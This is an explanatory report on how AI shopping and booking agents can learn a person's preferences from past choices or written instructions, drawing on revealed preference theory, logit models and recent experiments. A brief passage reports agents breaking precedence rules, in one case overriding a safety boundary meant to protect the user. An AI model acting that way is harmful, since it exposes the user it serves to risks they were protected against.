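# Using a person's past choices to align an AI agent: what it requires and when it fails

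## What choice data is and how an AI agent uses it

People have begun to use AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, to make purchases, bookings and investments. An agent needs information about what the person wants, and a record of their past choices is one way to provide it. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since the 1930s, but using those inferences to guide an agent that spends the person's money is much more recent.

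*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) shows how a reasonable instruction can go wrong with the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought to mention it. The traveller is the principal, the person the agent acts for. With a list of the principal's earlier bookings, the agent might have learned that they usually pay a little more for a short connection.

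Retailers already use past purchases to help fill customers' carts. Woolworths Group's *Woolworths takes the hassle out of the weekly shop* (2026) describes Olive, the Australian supermarket's assistant, which plans meals and builds a basket for the customer to review and approve before checkout. Another feature in the same app, Smart Baskets, predicts recurring weekly items and suggests additions based on the customer's past shopping. Canstar's *Woolies launches revamped AI chatbot* adds that customers can put the whole predicted basket in their cart at once or remove items from it. Woolworths lists Smart Baskets separately from Olive, so it is unclear how far purchase history shapes Olive's own suggestions. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, introduced in May 2026, goes further. It draws on a customer's shopping history, searches past orders to fill a cart, and can buy an item once it falls to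 a price the customer has set.

Choice data, in the full sense, records the menu of options a person faced as well as the one they took. A purchase history records only what they took, so a receipt for oat milk looks the same whether the shopper prefers oat milk or the shop had run out of everything else. Researchers sometimes have to rebuild the menu afterwards. For example, *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tests its agent on a London dataset that starts with travellers' trip diaries and adds the routes, times and costs of the modes each traveller did not take.

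A stated preference is one a person describes in words, such as "I hate long layovers." A revealed preference is one inferred from the person's choices. Someone who pays extra to avoid a long layover reveals a similar preference and shows a price they will pay for it. Stated preferences are easy to confuse with "stated choices," the term transport and marketing researchers use when survey respondents pick among hypothetical options. Six of the seven datasets that Arcanjo and colleagues use contain stated choices. This report counts them as choice data because the respondents chose from menus, though nobody had to pay for the car or board the train they picked.

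### What a consistency test can establish

Before Paul Samuelson, economists explained purchases by utility, often understood as a quantity of satisfaction inside the buyer. In 1938, Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. Keita (2012), in *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics*, describes the aim as making economics an empirical science by ridding it of psychological concepts with no empirical content. In Samuelson's approach, if a shopper buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, the purchase alone reveals that they prefer A to B.

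The idea yields a test. Suppose a loaf costs $1 and a cheese $2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for $5, although two loaves and one cheese would have cost $4. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys two loaves and one cheese for $5, although the earlier basket would now have cost $4. Each basket has beaten the other while the other was cheaper, and no stable taste for more over less can produce that. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that cycles of this sort, possibly running through many baskets, are the only way such data can fail. In the formulation of Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a dataset fits a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict relation in it. Hal Varian gave this condition its usual name, the generalized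 axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. (A utility function, in this modern sense, is just a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher ones.)

Passing GARP shows that some utility function fits the choices, but not which one. A single purchase cannot form a cycle, so a shopper with one recorded purchase always passes, and an agent learns almost nothing about their taste from the result. Economists and computer scientists call it underdetermination when several preferences fit the same choices. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that their own method has this problem, since a limited number of observations typically cannot identify a single preference.

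This matters more for an agent than it did for Samuelson, who could stop at describing purchases. An agent will face menus the principal never saw, and to rank those options it needs a particular utility function, or at least probabilities over several. GARP is also a strict test for real people, since a single careless purchase can make a long record fail it.

### What an hour is worth to a traveller

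Suppose the agent has seen two of the traveller's flight bookings. In one, the traveller paid $80 more to avoid a 4-hour layover. In the other, they refused to pay $150 more for a flight that would have saved 3 hours. If the flights in each choice were otherwise alike, and each hour matters equally to the traveller, the first booking implies that an hour is worth at least $20 to them, and the second that it is worth at most $50.

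Now the agent finds a flight that costs $70 more and saves 2 hours, or $35 per hour saved. The two past bookings are consistent with any value from $20 to $50 an hour, and they give no reason to favour one value in that range over another. A traveller who values an hour at $25 should refuse the flight and one who values it at $45 should take it, so the agent can't tell from the bookings whether to book it.

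The bounds also assume that the traveller never slips. Perhaps they were tired when they paid the $80, or misread the arrival time. The usual repair is the logit choice model, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. Arcanjo and colleagues use the standard form. Each option has a utility, computed as a weighted sum of its attributes, plus a random part that stands for whatever the researcher cannot observe. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability that a person picks option *j* from a menu is

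$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(u_j)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k)}$$

where *u* is the part of utility that the attributes account for. With two flights, one of which costs *c* dollars more and saves *h* hours, this reduces to

$$P(\text{pays more}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{vh - c}{s}\right)}$$

Here *v* is the value of an hour to the traveller and *s* is a noise level in dollars. When *vh* equals *c*, the traveller is indifferent and the probability is one half. If *s* is $20, the traveller chooses an option that is $20 better 73% of the time, and one that is $100 better more than 99% of the time.

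The agent then works backwards from choices to the value of an hour with Bayes' rule:

$$p(v \mid D) \propto p(v) \prod_t P(y_t \mid v)$$

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to each hourly value *v* after seeing the choice data *D*. The prior, *p*(*v*), is the probability it assigned before seeing any of this person's choices. Each *P*(*y*ₜ | *v*) is the logit probability of the choice the person made on occasion *t*. Multiplying the *P*(*y*ₜ | *v*) terms together assumes that the choices are independent of one another once *v* is fixed.

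For the traveller, take five candidate values with an equal prior of 20% each, and the noise level of $20.

| Value of an hour | Chance of paying $80 to save 4 hours | Chance of refusing $150 to save 3 hours | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 12% | >99% | 6% |
| $20 | 50% | 99% | 23% |
| $35 | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| $50 | >99% | 50% | 23% |
| $60 | >99% | 18% | 8% |

The bounds are no longer hard. Values of $10 and $60 are now possible, but their combined probability falls from 40% to about 14%. The values at the edge, $20 and $50, also become less likely relative to $35, because a traveller who is close to indifferent would often have chosen the other way.

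The logit model can also account for inconsistent choices. Suppose the traveller who paid $80 to save 4 hours had also declined to pay $30 to save 2 hours. No single hourly value fits both choices exactly, since the first implies at least $20 an hour and the second at most $15. Under the model, a traveller who values an hour at $23 would still make both choices about one time in five.

How soft the bounds become depends on *s*, and the agent has to get that number from somewhere. Raise it to $100 and the two outer values keep 37% of the probability, so the two bookings have taught the agent almost nothing. Shrink it towards zero and the hard bounds return. (Whether people's errors really follow this pattern is a separate problem, and a large one.)

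The two bookings don't settle whether the agent should buy at the $70 offer. Averaged over the table, the chance that the traveller would accept it is 51%, and the expected value of an hour is about $36, which favours buying by a dollar or two. That slim margin comes from the prior, because the bookings do little to distinguish between values that lie within the bounds. If the agent had started out thinking low values more likely, with 30% each on $10 and $20, 20% on $35 and 10% each on the top two, the same bookings would lead to an acceptance chance of 41% and an expected hourly value of about $30, and the agent should not buy.

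At a cold start, when an agent has no record of a person's choices, its predictions depend entirely on its prior. A company usually builds this prior by fitting a model to earlier customers' choices, then starts each new customer from the average, with a spread around it. A new service has no earlier customers, so Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model instead. For a survey on Swiss intercity travel, they describe a traveller in a prompt, with details such as age, income and purpose of trip, and ask how many francs this person would pay to save an hour. They use a formula to convert the answer into the weights of a logit model, and the agent updates those weights by Bayes' rule as it observes real choices.

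Across seven datasets, this raised accuracy at cold start by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformative prior. The largest gain was on the London trips, from 22% to 62%, though a model fitted to other Londoners' choices reached 78%. On a score that also penalises misplaced confidence, the language model's guess did about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people. The ranges the language model gave as plausible were also too narrow, and the researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before the agent could learn from choices at a normal rate. With the original ranges, the agent would have kept close to its first guess despite growing evidence against it.

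### How the choices reach the agent

Most current agents run on language models, and the easiest way to give such a model choice data is to put it in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, and any learning happens while it reads the prompt. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Its prompt first tells the model that it is a recommendation system and describes the decision, which is how to split a budget between two assets when only one of them will pay out. The prompt then gives a table of the customer's past rounds, with the prices and the split the customer chose, followed by 25 new sets of prices for which the model must recommend splits. The customers were simulated, so the researchers knew each one's preferences exactly, but the prompt contained neither the utility function nor its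 parameters. For the traveller, the equivalent would be two short entries, each listing the flights on offer and marking the one they booked, followed by today's flights.

The alternative is to fit a choice model first, as in the table above, and let the agent act on its output. The language model may still search for flights and fill in the forms, but the flights are ranked using an estimated hourly value. One advantage is that the traveller can inspect the estimate and object if "an hour is worth $36 to you" seems wrong. A language model that has read two bookings in its prompt can pick a flight without producing such a number, and if asked for one, it may give a figure it didn't use.

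The evidence is mixed on which of these predicts better. Ellis and Huang gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each subject's 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and had it predict 13 new choices. They also fitted a standard model of risk preference with logit errors to the same 13 choices. The language model got 74% right and the fitted model 75%, a difference well within chance. However, the two gave the same prediction only 80% of the time. Each question had two options, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one was right. Their near-equal totals imply that each was right in about half of those cases. The two models seem to have extracted somewhat different information from the same choices.

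Arcanjo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the explicit model. Putting past choices in the prompt was never significantly better than using them to update a prior, and on some datasets it was up to 18 points less accurate. They ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, in compressed form with its reasoning mode off, whereas Ellis and Huang used a frontier model of its time with extended thinking on. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement between the two experiments. The tasks also differ, since a lottery pair has only a few numbers, while some of the vehicle surveys vary price, range, charging and brand at once.

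Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until it assigns higher probability to the options this person took, after which the record no longer has to appear in the prompt. A few dozen bookings are very little to train on, and the model may memorise them without learning the trade-off behind them. The operator also has to keep and refresh separate weights for every customer, although small add-on modules take less storage than whole models. Kim and colleagues, Ellis and Huang, and Arcanjo and colleagues didn't change their models' weights, so their results don't show how well fine-tuning on one person's choices would work.

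Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training general-purpose chatbots, also uses people's comparisons, but it pools them across many people to train one model for everybody. An agent booking for this traveller needs to know how much this traveller values an hour, and an average across many people could be wrong for nearly all of them.

### Match rate and welfare loss

There are two common ways to score such an agent, and they can give conflicting results. Ellis and Huang hold out some of a person's choices from the agent and use the match rate, which is the share of those held-out choices that the agent predicts correctly. In their experiment, the held-out choices were each subject's answers to 13 lottery pairs, given after the agent had received all its information.

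Welfare loss measures how much worse off the person is with the agent's pick than with their own best option. Kim and colleagues compute it for each new problem as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{|U(x^*) - U(y)|}{|U(x^*)|}$$

where *U* is the customer's utility function, *x\** the split that is best for them and *y* the split the agent recommends, and they average the result over the 25 problems. A match rate would be of little use in their setting. An agent that recommends putting 61% of the budget in one asset when the customer's best split is 60% has missed, and the miss costs the customer almost nothing.

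With flights, the two scores can rank agents differently. Suppose an hour is worth $40 to the traveller, and two agents each predict 20 held-out choices. One agent wrongly turns down three offers to save 2 hours for $70. Each mistake would cost the traveller $10, for a total loss of $30, and the agent's match rate is 85%. The other agent makes one mistake, turning down an offer to save 6 hours for $60. Its match rate is 95%, but the traveller would lose $180.

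Welfare loss is closer to what a principal cares about, but computing it requires knowing the utility function. Kim and colleagues knew it because they had written it. They also divide by *U*(*x\**), so their percentages depend on where the utility function's zero is set, which is arbitrary. This makes the percentages better for comparing agents on one customer than for comparing customers with each other. Real people have no written utility function, but an evaluator can estimate one from their choices and measure losses in dollars, as in the flight example. An error in the assumed choice model may then distort the agent's picks and the evaluator's score in the same direction. The match rate doesn't depend on a choice model, but it treats whatever the person chose as correct, including the booking they made while tired.

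## Whether past choices tell an agent more than written instructions

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, 267 subjects made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would choose lotteries on their behalf. Claude matched 74% of their decisions in 13 new pairs when it had each person's earlier choices, and 71% when it had only the prompt.

The three-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this size (p < 0.001), but it is small, about one extra correct prediction in every 30. Claude correctly predicted 65% of choices even with no information about the subject, presumably because some pairs have an obvious answer and many people feel similarly about risk. A prompt added 6 points to that, and 13 choices added 9. The fitted risk model and a more flexible one both did about as well as Claude, so there may not be much more to learn from 13 choices.

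The advantage held for all three types of lottery pair in the experiment.

| Type of pair | Number among the 13 new pairs | Match rate from choices | Match rate from prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Behavioural | 6 | 70% | 66% |

In an easy pair, one lottery either pays far more on average or gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. Hard pairs have closer averages, more possible prizes or no obvious rule of thumb for choosing between them. Behavioural pairs test for a particular kind of inconsistency, explained below.

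Agents given prompts got one in 20 of the easy pairs wrong, compared with one in 100 for agents given past choices, even though a prompt should do no harm on these pairs. This may be because Claude took the prompts too literally. Someone who writes "go for the highest chance of winning" probably expects the agent to make an exception when the other lottery pays far more, just as the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight expected it to avoid an absurd layover.

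The design favoured choices in one respect, because seven of the new pairs closely resembled old ones. Five were slight variations, and two repeated an old pair with the stakes multiplied by ten. The other six, the behavioural pairs, used different probabilities from before. A traveller's past choices would rarely resemble the next booking so closely. Instructions ought to be most useful in unfamiliar situations, which the experiment didn't include. On the other hand, Ellis and Huang excluded people whose prompts were useless (two were empty and one read "select A"), which raised the average for prompts. They also excluded 23 people who had pasted text into the prompt box, so the result applies to prompts that people write unaided.

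### Whether two choices are enough

Ellis and Huang also report that as few as two choices can predict as well as a prompt. They repeated the predictions, giving Claude only some of each subject's earlier choices. Two easy choices raised the match rate to 68%, still significantly below the 71% for prompts. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer provides little information about the person. Two hard choices, or two behavioural ones, matched the prompts' average.

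"Match" may mean only that the researchers found no significant difference, which doesn't prove that the two are equal. The main comparison between choices and prompts had a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the comparison with two choices was about as precise, a shortfall of up to 1.8 points would have counted as a match, which is 30% of the improvement a prompt gave over no information. To show equality, the researchers would have to set a margin in advance, such as one point either way, and find that the whole confidence interval fell inside it. With a standard error of 0.9 points, the interval would be too wide to fit, even if the two averages were identical.

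A safer reading is that two informative choices give an agent most of what a typical prompt does. That would still be useful to a company with new customers, since answering two questions takes less effort than writing a paragraph. The comparison is with the average prompt, however, and some people write much better ones. (How fast accuracy rises with more choices in other tasks is a separate question.)

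### What the prompts left out

The subjects' prompts might have done worse because written instructions convey preferences poorly, or because of what these subjects wrote. Ellis and Huang tested this by having Claude write a prompt for each subject from the subject's 13 choices, following the same instructions the subject had received. An agent that saw only this prompt matched 73% of the new choices, significantly more than the 71% from the subjects' own prompts and not significantly different from the 74% from the choices themselves. A written description can therefore contain nearly all the useful information in 13 lottery choices.

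Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the human prompts 239. They also differed in emphasis, with "highest" and "chance" about five times as common in the human prompts and "expected" and "value" about seven times as common in Claude's. The agents using the two prompts agreed more often when a subject's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's version, but similarity explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement.

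Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty articulating their preferences. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out that people don't know their preferences well enough to describe them. Claude's prompts were summaries of choices, so they could include tendencies the subject had never noticed. If people know what they want but write too little, a longer form or an interview would help. A longer form wouldn't help somebody who is mistaken about what drives their choices, because they would repeat the mistake in it.

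A language model also had trouble writing a good description. When Ellis and Huang repeated the study with GPT-5.4 as the agent, the main results were similar, but GPT reached only 71% with prompts it had written from the choices, no better than with the subjects' own. It reached 74% with the prompts Claude had written, so it could use a better description than it wrote.

### People whose choices are harder to describe

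The behavioural pairs draw on a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Take odds that Ellis and Huang used, with made-up prizes of $30 and $40:

- Lottery A pays $30 for certain, and lottery B pays $40 with a probability of 80%.
- Lottery C pays $30 with a probability of 25%, and lottery D pays $40 with a probability of 20%.

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, doesn't allow this. It values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a person prefers A to B when

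$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40)$$

and prefers C to D when

$$0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$$

Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by four gives the first, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Economists call a switch from A to D the common ratio effect. A related pattern, the common consequence effect, appears when B is replaced by a lottery with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options then include a 75% chance of $30, and removing it from both leaves C and D, so again the preference shouldn't change.

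Each subject could show up to four such effects in the first 13 pairs, counting switches in either direction. A quarter showed none, 52% showed one or two, and 23% showed three or four. Among people who showed none, the match rate was only about one point higher with choices than with prompts, and the difference wasn't significant. Each additional effect lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices, so the advantage of choices was about six points larger for people who showed all four effects than for those who showed none.

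Some of these effects probably come from carelessness. A person who chose at random would show two of the four on average, and no agent could predict their choices well, which may be part of why both match rates fall. But carelessness doesn't explain why the gap between the two rates grows, because both agents would match random choices half the time and the gap would disappear.

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these effects have more to describe. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to convey how much they value different amounts of money. Someone who doesn't may also have to explain how they treat probabilities, which few people have the words to do, even though their choices reflect both. The finding is a correlation from a study that also looked at IQ, personality and attitudes to risk, so it needs to be replicated. But it fits this explanation better than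 the claim that everyone is bad at writing prompts.

### Whether some people do better with prompts

Choices gave the better match rate for 46% of subjects, prompts did for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. It is tempting to conclude that more than a quarter of people should write instructions. The split gives little support for that, as a calculation from the published figures shows. (The calculation is not in Ellis and Huang's paper.)

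The two agents made different predictions on 25% of the questions, or about three of the 13 for a typical subject, and one of them was right each time. The choice-based agent's average advantage was 3.4 points in the more exact version of the result, which means it was right in about 57% of the disagreements. If this small edge were the same for every subject, and every question were equally likely to produce a disagreement, then on each question there would be a 14.2% chance that only the choice-based agent was right and a 10.8% chance that only the other agent was. Over 13 questions, chance alone would then give the split in the second row.

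| | Choices better | Prompt better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 46% | 28% | 27% |
| Expected if everyone had the same edge | 48% | 30% | 22% |

If some people did much better with prompts and others with choices, there should be more winners on both sides than chance predicts, and fewer ties. The reported figures show slightly fewer winners and more ties. Real differences between people may still exist, as the results on Allais's puzzle suggest, but about three disagreements per person are too few for the split to reveal them.

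The same problem affects the study's findings on delegation. Subjects chose which of the two agents should act for them, and excluding ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which was not significantly different from chance. Most acted on their beliefs, since 82% delegated to an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those beliefs were often wrong. Those who chose the prompt-based agent thought on average that it was more accurate, but for them it was less accurate. Those who chose the choice-based agent were right that it was more accurate but greatly overestimated by how much.

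Always picking the choice-based agent is a stricter comparison than a coin flip. That rule would have been right in 46 of every 74 untied cases, or about 62% (again calculated from the published figures), so the subjects did no better by using their knowledge of themselves. But their failure is less dramatic than it looks. If the choice-based agent had the same small advantage for every subject, nobody could expect to beat 62%, because which agent came out ahead would otherwise depend on luck in a few disagreements. With only about 195 untied subjects, the study can also barely distinguish 56% from 62%.

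### Skill at instructing and knowledge of oneself

Other experiments help separate the two explanations for poor prompts. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same goal, so that differences in taste couldn't explain differences in results. Participants wrote prompts for AI agents to haggle over a used Toyota Camry, both as buyer and as seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Participants could run as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts, and they earned a larger bonus the more their agents gained.

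Results varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves. A numerical representation of the prompts' text explained about 63% of the variation in outcomes, and measured traits of the prompt writers explained about 17%. Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas, records in his notes that changing the AI model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency" and argue that it could become a new source of economic inequality.

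The agents knew nothing about their principals apart from the prompt, so prompts unsurprisingly mattered. More interestingly, outcomes still differed greatly even though people had the same goal and unlimited practice. An agent that learned from choices would depend less on its principal's writing, but it wouldn't have helped in this market, because everyone wanted as much money as possible and there was no taste to infer. The better prompts supplied strategy, and a list of someone's past purchases contains little of that.

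People's intuitions about strategy can be wrong too. MIT Sloan describes an online contest in February 2025 in which participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

People may misjudge what drives their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 professionals pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. The scenarios differed in urgency, writing effort, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four features by how much they mattered. On average they ranked urgency first, but in their 750 choices effort had the strongest influence and urgency had almost none.

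Lai and colleagues then compared simple rules for predicting the choices. A rule with weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of them correctly. Equal weights got 58.9%, and weights based on the choices got 61.3%. The 3.6-point gap between ranking-based and choice-based weights is close to the one Ellis and Huang found, and equals 27 of the 750 comparisons.

The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests, partly because no one in it wrote an instruction. Urgency and effort were nearly tied in the rankings, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, yet the ranking-based rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort only 30%. The choice-based rule was tested on the same comparisons used to set its weights, although a machine-learning model still scored 60.5% on comparisons it hadn't seen. The rules also used group averages, so the scores don't show how well one person's ranking would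 predict that person's own choices.

The timing of participants' explanations is more persuasive evidence. About 20% of the explanations they gave immediately after a choice mentioned urgency, but 66% of participants mentioned it in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with urgent emails sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Someone writing instructions for an agent is also working from memory, so they could exaggerate vivid or respectable reasons too.

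Comfort with AI mattered in both studies. In the email study, people uncomfortable with AI ranked the features in almost the reverse of the order their choices implied. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the advantage of choices over prompts was smaller for people comfortable with AI.

How concrete a statement is also seems to matter. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 people who said how much they cared about broad qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated actual answers. People who valued a quality tended to prefer models that other users considered strong on it. But these stated priorities didn't predict how much a person's ratings depended on an answer's length, while written feedback did. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made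 the request in an earlier conversation.

By the same logic, a travel agent would learn less from "comfort matters to me" than from "I'd pay $100 to avoid changing planes." Past choices have limits too. In Chen and colleagues' data, where the typical person had six conversations, no kind of personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by more than 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general improved them by 1.11 points.

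### What only an instruction can convey

Suppose the traveller has a severe peanut allergy. A record of 200 grocery orders without peanuts is consistent with an allergy, but also with a mild dislike or with never having thought about peanuts. Under the logit choice model, the estimated chance of a peanut purchase can fall towards zero as the record grows, but it never reaches zero, and a large enough discount would raise it again. One written sentence can tell the agent about the allergy, a spending cap or a refusal to buy from a particular company. These limits hold whatever the discount, whereas in a model fitted to choices, a large enough discount can normally outweigh anything.

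Instructions also cover situations that the principal has never faced. If the traveller is about to fly with a baby for the first time, their old bookings may be misleading, because they made them when they could run to catch a connection. An instruction can also give the reason for a change. If the traveller says "I've hurt my back," an agent can work out that a longer layover might now be better than a tight connection, and that an aisle seat is worth paying for. Finally, the principal can correct an instruction by editing it, whereas correcting an estimate based on past choices could take several more bookings that the principal may not want.

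But people seldom write enough instructions. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes users' directly stated preferences as often highly informative but typically sparse. Interviews are one way to get more. In *Project Deal*, an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, Claude first asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into a custom prompt for their agent.

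Ellis and Huang's result with AI-written prompts suggests that an agent could draft a description from the principal's choices and let the principal edit it, adding the allergy and the baby. This would combine past choices with written instructions. But someone who wrongly believes they care most about urgency might make an accurate draft less accurate. Ellis and Huang didn't test edited prompts, so it isn't clear whether editing would help more than it hurt.

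### When choices and instructions conflict

A person's written instructions and past choices sometimes point to different options. Ellis and Huang took the questions on which the prompt-based and choice-based agents disagreed and gave the model both the prompt and the past choices. Claude gave the prompt-based agent's answer 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time on its own set of disagreements, which made up 28% of questions.

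Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to training. They describe Anthropic's method as explicitly prioritizing a user's stated goals, and OpenAI's as relying on human feedback without that priority. Their explanation is a guess based on public descriptions of the two methods, and they did not test it experimentally.

Following the prompt so often probably made Claude less accurate. The choices pointed to the right answer in about 57% of the conflicts and the prompts in the other 43%. If Claude's decision about which to follow had nothing to do with which was right, it would have been correct in about 48% of conflicts, and its overall match rate would have been about two points lower than with choices alone. Adding a prompt to a good record of choices could then leave the agent worse at predicting the principal. (This too is a calculation from the published figures.)

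Past choices shouldn't always override written instructions. A split of 57 to 43 is close to even, and it comes from lotteries, where no one had a constraint like an allergy. If the traveller writes "no more red-eye flights" after booking three of them, they may be making a resolution, and an agent that books a fourth has ignored its newest information. It would help the agent to know how often they have kept such resolutions. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) raises the question of whether language models interpret a statement in light of the speaker's earlier choices and how often they kept their word. It cites an experiment with one-off games in which GPT-5 predicted players' moves from what they had said beforehand. GPT-5 was more accurate than human forecasters on average, but it was much less accurate for players who defected than for those who cooperated.

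A company could tell the model which source takes priority, but models follow such rules unreliably. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on conflicts between an agent's memory and its written procedures. With an explicit rule of precedence in the system prompt, the small model Llama-3.1-8B still broke the rule in 59% of factual conflicts, and even the most compliant model broke it in 10% of conflicts over permissions. That model's better compliance on permissions also overrode a safety boundary meant to protect the user. The order of the text can also matter. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on messages containing two conflicting instructions, and found that 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. Both studies concern conflicts between pieces of text, and models may treat a table of past bookings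 differently.

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models neglect what an operator has learned from a user's behaviour. A language model chose among tools for a user and saw a percentage for each tool that reflected the user's learned preferences. Depending on how the percentages were presented, the model passed over the user's top tool in 61% to 87% of ordinary requests. It was right in 41% to 46% of cases when it followed the percentages and in 12% to 17% when it didn't. Those figures may exaggerate the harm from ignoring the percentages, since the model could have done so on harder requests. But a rule to always pick the top tool left test accuracy at 31%, while a separate program that made the choice itself reached 46%.

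For the traveller, this suggests leaving some decisions to ordinary software instead of the language model. The software can remove every flight that breaks a stated limit and rank the rest using the hourly value estimated from past bookings. The language model would turn "I can't do red-eyes any more" into a limit on departure times, and ask the traveller about that limit if their latest booking was a red-eye.

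## How many choices an agent needs

Two bookings put the traveller's value of an hour between $20 and $50, but only if every hour is worth the same to them. Saving 2 hours would then be worth $40 to $100. If the agent assumes only that saving more time is never worse, the range widens to between $0 and $150. Saving 2 hours may be worth nothing if, for example, saving 4 got the traveller home for dinner and saving 2 wouldn't have. It can't be worth more than $150, because they refused to pay that much to save 3 hours.

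More bookings would narrow the range. But flights also differ in departure time, airline and number of stops, and each could change what an hour is worth. If the agent assumes nothing about how these factors combine, it may never have enough bookings. Beigman and Vohra proved a version of this for shopping baskets in 2006. They allowed any utility function that rises with the amount of each good and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam, 2012) concludes from their result that no finite set of purchases allows accurate predictions in general, however much computing power the agent has.

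Utility functions of this kind are very flexible. For any number of purchases, say a thousand, there are that many combinations of prices and budget at which a shopper could buy more or less of some good, independently each time, and still be maximising an increasing and concave utility function. An agent that had seen 999 of those purchases could not tell whether the shopper would buy more or less of the good in the last one. Requiring concavity doesn't help, because by Afriat's theorem any record of purchases that fits an increasing utility function also fits one that is both increasing and concave.

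The proof relies on worst-case prices, so real purchase records can still be useful. But it shows that an agent must make further assumptions, and the number of choices it needs depends heavily on what those assumptions are.

### How much an assumption saves

The most common restriction is to treat utility as a weighted sum, as the logit model does. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, calculated how many purchases an agent then needs. Their shopper chooses among *d* goods, each worth a fixed amount per unit, and always buys the best basket they can afford. Prices and budgets vary at random, future ones come from the same distribution as past ones, and ties never occur. To predict new purchases with an error rate of at most *ε*, the agent needs no more than a constant times

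$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

past purchases, where *δ* is the probability that an unrepresentative record makes the agent miss its target. In the worst case, no method can manage with fewer than a constant times

$$\frac{(d-1) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of purchases needed grows as *d*/*ε*, so doubling the number of goods or halving the error rate requires about twice as many.

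The upper limit also holds for any choice in which the person scores each option by a weighted sum of its attributes and picks the one with the highest score, so *d* can be the number of attributes of a flight. With four attributes and an error rate of 10%, *d*/*ε* is 40. The result doesn't specify the constant that multiplies *d*/*ε*, so the number of choices needed could be several times higher or lower. This makes the formula more useful for comparing tasks than for deciding how many choices to collect. An attribute counts towards *d* unless the agent knows beforehand that the person doesn't care about it. If the agent knows this about airline and aircraft type, it needs fewer bookings to learn about the rest.

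Any prediction worse for the shopper than their best basket counts as an error, whether it costs them a cent or $500. The target is therefore closer to a match rate than to welfare loss, and an agent that only has to avoid expensive mistakes could need to observe fewer purchases.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the number much further. Some goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like the flour and butter in a recipe. If everything a shopper buys is like this, Balcan and colleagues show that the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with the number of goods, because one basket reveals the proportions. But the assumption is far from true for most shopping, and an agent that made it would confidently mispredict the shopper's next purchase after seeing only one.

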